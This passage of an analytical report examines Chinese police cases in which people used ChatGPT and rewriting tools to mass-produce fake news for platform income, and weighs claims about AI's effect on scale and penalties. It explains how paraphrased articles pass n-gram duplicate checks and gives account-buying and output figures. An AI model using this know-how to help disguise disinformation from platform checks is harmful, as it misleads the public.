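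The police ministry's August 2026 list of rumours about businesses allows a rough check of Daum's claim, because it includes cases with and without AI. Besides Xue, one other person on the list had used AI tools to fake a car crash, according to the ministry, and both received administrative penalties, like nearly everyone else. The only criminal case was against a man in Shanghai who posted invented claims about a company, and the list mentions no AI tool in his case. Two cases are too few to show that police treat AI users the same as everyone else, but nothing in the list suggests that using AI made the penalty heavier.

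### How a reworded article passes a duplicate check

The reports on Hong do not explain how Baijiahao's duplicate check works. A common way to find copied text is to break each article into short runs of words and count how many of them also appear in another article. A straight copy shares nearly all of them. So does a copy with only the place name changed, which means that moving the accident from one city to another would probably not have been enough to get Hong's articles through. Rewording removes most of the shared runs and leaves the facts alone, as in this invented pair:

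- A lorry overturned on the river bridge on Monday, injuring three people.
- Three people suffered injuries at the start of the week when a truck tipped over while crossing the river.

Both sentences clearly describe the same accident, but they share no sequence of three words. A platform could compare facts instead of wording, but it might then reject honest articles, since two newspapers covering the same real accident also report the same facts.

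A prosecutor in Shanghai's Hongkou district described the same weakness to CCTV News in July 2026, saying that a rewritten article is more likely to pass an originality check the less it repeats its source. The case concerned a man surnamed Zhang, who had used AI rewriting software to collect a platform's subsidies for original work. In about two months in 2024, he obtained a little over 18,000 yuan through 1,099 accounts belonging to people recruited online. A court convicted him of fraud and gave him a suspended six-month sentence.

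Zhang's articles got past the platform's software, but police on online patrol noticed that many articles with similar headlines had appeared on the same day. Much the same happened to Hong.

### What Hong gained

Hong's articles averaged roughly 700 clicks an account, or 600 if there were 25 accounts. No outlet gave figures for single accounts, so one article may have done well while many others got almost no clicks. Rewriting presumably let Hong publish some twenty articles where the duplicate check would otherwise have accepted only one or a few, but the total audience was still small.

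ChatGPT probably also saved Hong little work. If every account carried its own version and each took twenty minutes to reword by hand, 21 versions would have taken him seven hours, or about a day's work. This estimate covers only the train story. Hong ran a publishing company and had reportedly bought many accounts, so he may have used the chatbot for other articles that police did not describe, in which case it saved him more.

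The different wordings also failed to keep the story hidden. Police came across the first article during their campaign against false content, and anyone could find the other versions by searching for details they shared with it, such as the nine deaths. Clarke also argued that ChatGPT had made it harder for censors to remove unwelcome stories. Hong's case is poor evidence for this, because police connected more than twenty accounts to one story and the posts came down. However, police could count only the versions they found, and they may have missed others.

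### Single posts made with AI

In many later cases, as in Hong's, someone used AI but did not need it. Sichuan's provincial police published ten cases of rumours made with AI in July 2024, according to *Sichuan Internet Police investigates and handles 10 typical cases of AI rumor-mongering* (Gou, 2024), a Cover News report. The police describe just one or two false items in nine of them.

Two of the nine cases closely resemble what Hong may have done with the 2021 accident. A person surnamed Chen saw a report that a bus in Chongqing had fallen into a river, killing ten people, and used AI software to change the location to Chengdu. Another, surnamed Zhu, did the same with a report of four deaths at a construction site in Qu County. Either of them could have changed the place name by hand in a few seconds, so these cases are not evidence that AI raised anyone's output.

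AI may have mattered more to a person surnamed Luo, who posted generated pictures of earthquake damage, because most people could not easily fake such pictures themselves. But that example shows AI expanding what one person can make, which has little to do with Clarke's argument about the number of versions.

### Mass production

The tenth Sichuan case is different because automation clearly raised the output. A person surnamed Zhou built an AI tool that wrote articles automatically and saved them as drafts in other people's accounts, and volunteers then published them. Police said that from November 2023 Zhou gathered more than 300 accounts and produced about 420,000 items, including an invented story about a baby abandoned in a supermarket. Even if Zhou had continued until the day police announced the case, that would be more than 1,500 items a day, which is more than one person could write.

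It is less clear that a chatbot like ChatGPT was necessary. Zhang Wenxi's magazine article *AI Generated Fake News is Taking Over my Family Group Chat* describes what seems to be the same tool, used in a case disclosed in April 2024. According to the article, the tool replaced words with synonyms and rearranged phrases, and produced as many as 190,000 articles a day. Software that swaps synonyms is much older than ChatGPT. Clarke compared the chatbot with human writers, over whom it has an enormous advantage, but its advantage over older rewriting software may be mostly that its text is more readable.

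A second Sichuan group, led by someone surnamed Yang, also came under criminal investigation for mass-producing AI articles. One article falsely claimed that Guangzhou would be the first Chinese city to ban food delivery, and it spread widely enough that delivery workers worried about their jobs. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025), which draws on a case list from China's internet regulator, gives no figure for the group's output, so the case is weaker evidence of scale than Zhou's.

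Police arrested three people from the Shaoxing group on 5 June 2023, a month after Hong was detained. Ma reported that in July police counted more than 1,500 purchased accounts and 3,000 false or unverified videos, for which the group had written fake captions with ChatGPT. *Two men sentenced for spreading AI-generated fake videos* (Quan, 2023) puts the totals at over 2,900 accounts and 10,000 videos by the time of the court's judgment. The increase probably reflects further investigation, because police were still reviewing accounts in July. If the group started in May, as police said, even the lower count means more than 80 videos a day. Zhang Wenxi writes that one member, who had left school after junior high and had no experience with computers, learned to make videos with a single click, the quickest in about a minute.

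The Shaoxing videos also reached far more people than Hong's articles. Twenty of them, about accidents and disasters in several provinces, drew more than 1.6 million views, or about 80,000 each. AI does not account for all of the difference, because these were videos on other platforms and the figure leaves out thousands of others that may have drawn few views. But the videos show that this kind of business could reach a much larger audience in 2023 than Hong did.

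### The Shanghai case

The best support for Clarke's argument is a case that police in Shanghai's Jiading district announced in March 2026. Several carmakers had complained of false stories about falling sales, battery fires and fatal accidents. Police traced the stories to two people, surnamed Liang and Guo. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the pair ran over 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, and their rewriting tools could produce more than 100 articles in five minutes. They had published about 700,000 pieces, which drew 80 million views and earned them a little over 80,000 yuan.

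The 700,000 in the Chinese report by 环球网, a state-run news site, is a count of postings, so it may include the same text on several accounts. Even if only one in ten was a separate article, writing those articles by hand at twenty minutes each would have taken one person more than eleven years of full-time work.

The Shanghai pair's postings each earned about 0.11 yuan and drew about 114 views on average, far fewer than the average for Hong's accounts. That is too little to pay writers, so a business like this depends on text that costs almost nothing, which Clarke said ChatGPT provides. At the pair's rate of about one yuan per thousand views, Hong's 15,000 clicks would have earned him about 15 yuan, although Baijiahao may have paid differently in 2023.

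Hong reportedly bought his accounts, an expense that a chatbot could not reduce. Liang and Guo needed thousands of accounts because the platform rewards they wanted went only to newly registered users. In a similar case in Jinzhong, Shanxi province, three people bought accounts registered in other people's names for 20 to 50 yuan each, according to ifeng's *山西晋中网安破获新型网络水军案* (2026). Police verified more than 7,800 such accounts, which would have cost at least 156,000 yuan if the three had paid for all of them.

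### Whether scale changes the charge

None of the charges in these cases requires the use of AI. Shaoxing police first suspected the group of disturbing public order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Public Security Arrests Group Creating Rumor Videos Using ChatGPT*. The court then convicted the company's two owners of fabricating and spreading false information and sentenced each to 13 months in prison with six months' probation. That crime also seems the better fit for Hong's story. The Jinzhong suspects face trial for infringing personal information, which concerns how they got the accounts, not how they wrote the articles.

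Daum's claim needs a qualification in the case of Liang and Guo, whom police suspect of illegal business operations. At 0.11 yuan a posting, the pair would have needed roughly 180,000 postings to reach the offence's threshold of 20,000 yuan in illegal gains. The law would treat handwritten postings the same way, but two people writing by hand would never have produced that many. AI can therefore help turn a minor violation into a crime by increasing the number of postings, even though the law does not mention AI.

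The two had not been convicted when these reports appeared, but a court in Shanghai's Baoshan district has convicted three partners on the same charge in a smaller case. From November 2023, the three used AI to rewrite popular articles and news, published them through recruits' accounts and split the traffic income with the recruits. They made a little over 50,000 yuan. The court found that they had fabricated false information and published it for payment. It sentenced them to terms of between 18 and 22 months and suspended the shortest. Legal Daily's *编撰虚假信息发布、恶意“薅”流量* (2026) reports the presiding judge's comment that a technical tool's neutrality does not automatically excuse its user.

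Producing a large volume of text does not always lead to a criminal case, however. Zhou produced 420,000 items in Sichuan and received only an administrative penalty, as Chen did for falsely placing one bus accident in Chengdu. Hong faced criminal detention with about twenty accounts and 15,000 clicks, so the amount of text that ChatGPT helped him produce is unlikely to explain why police treated his case as criminal.
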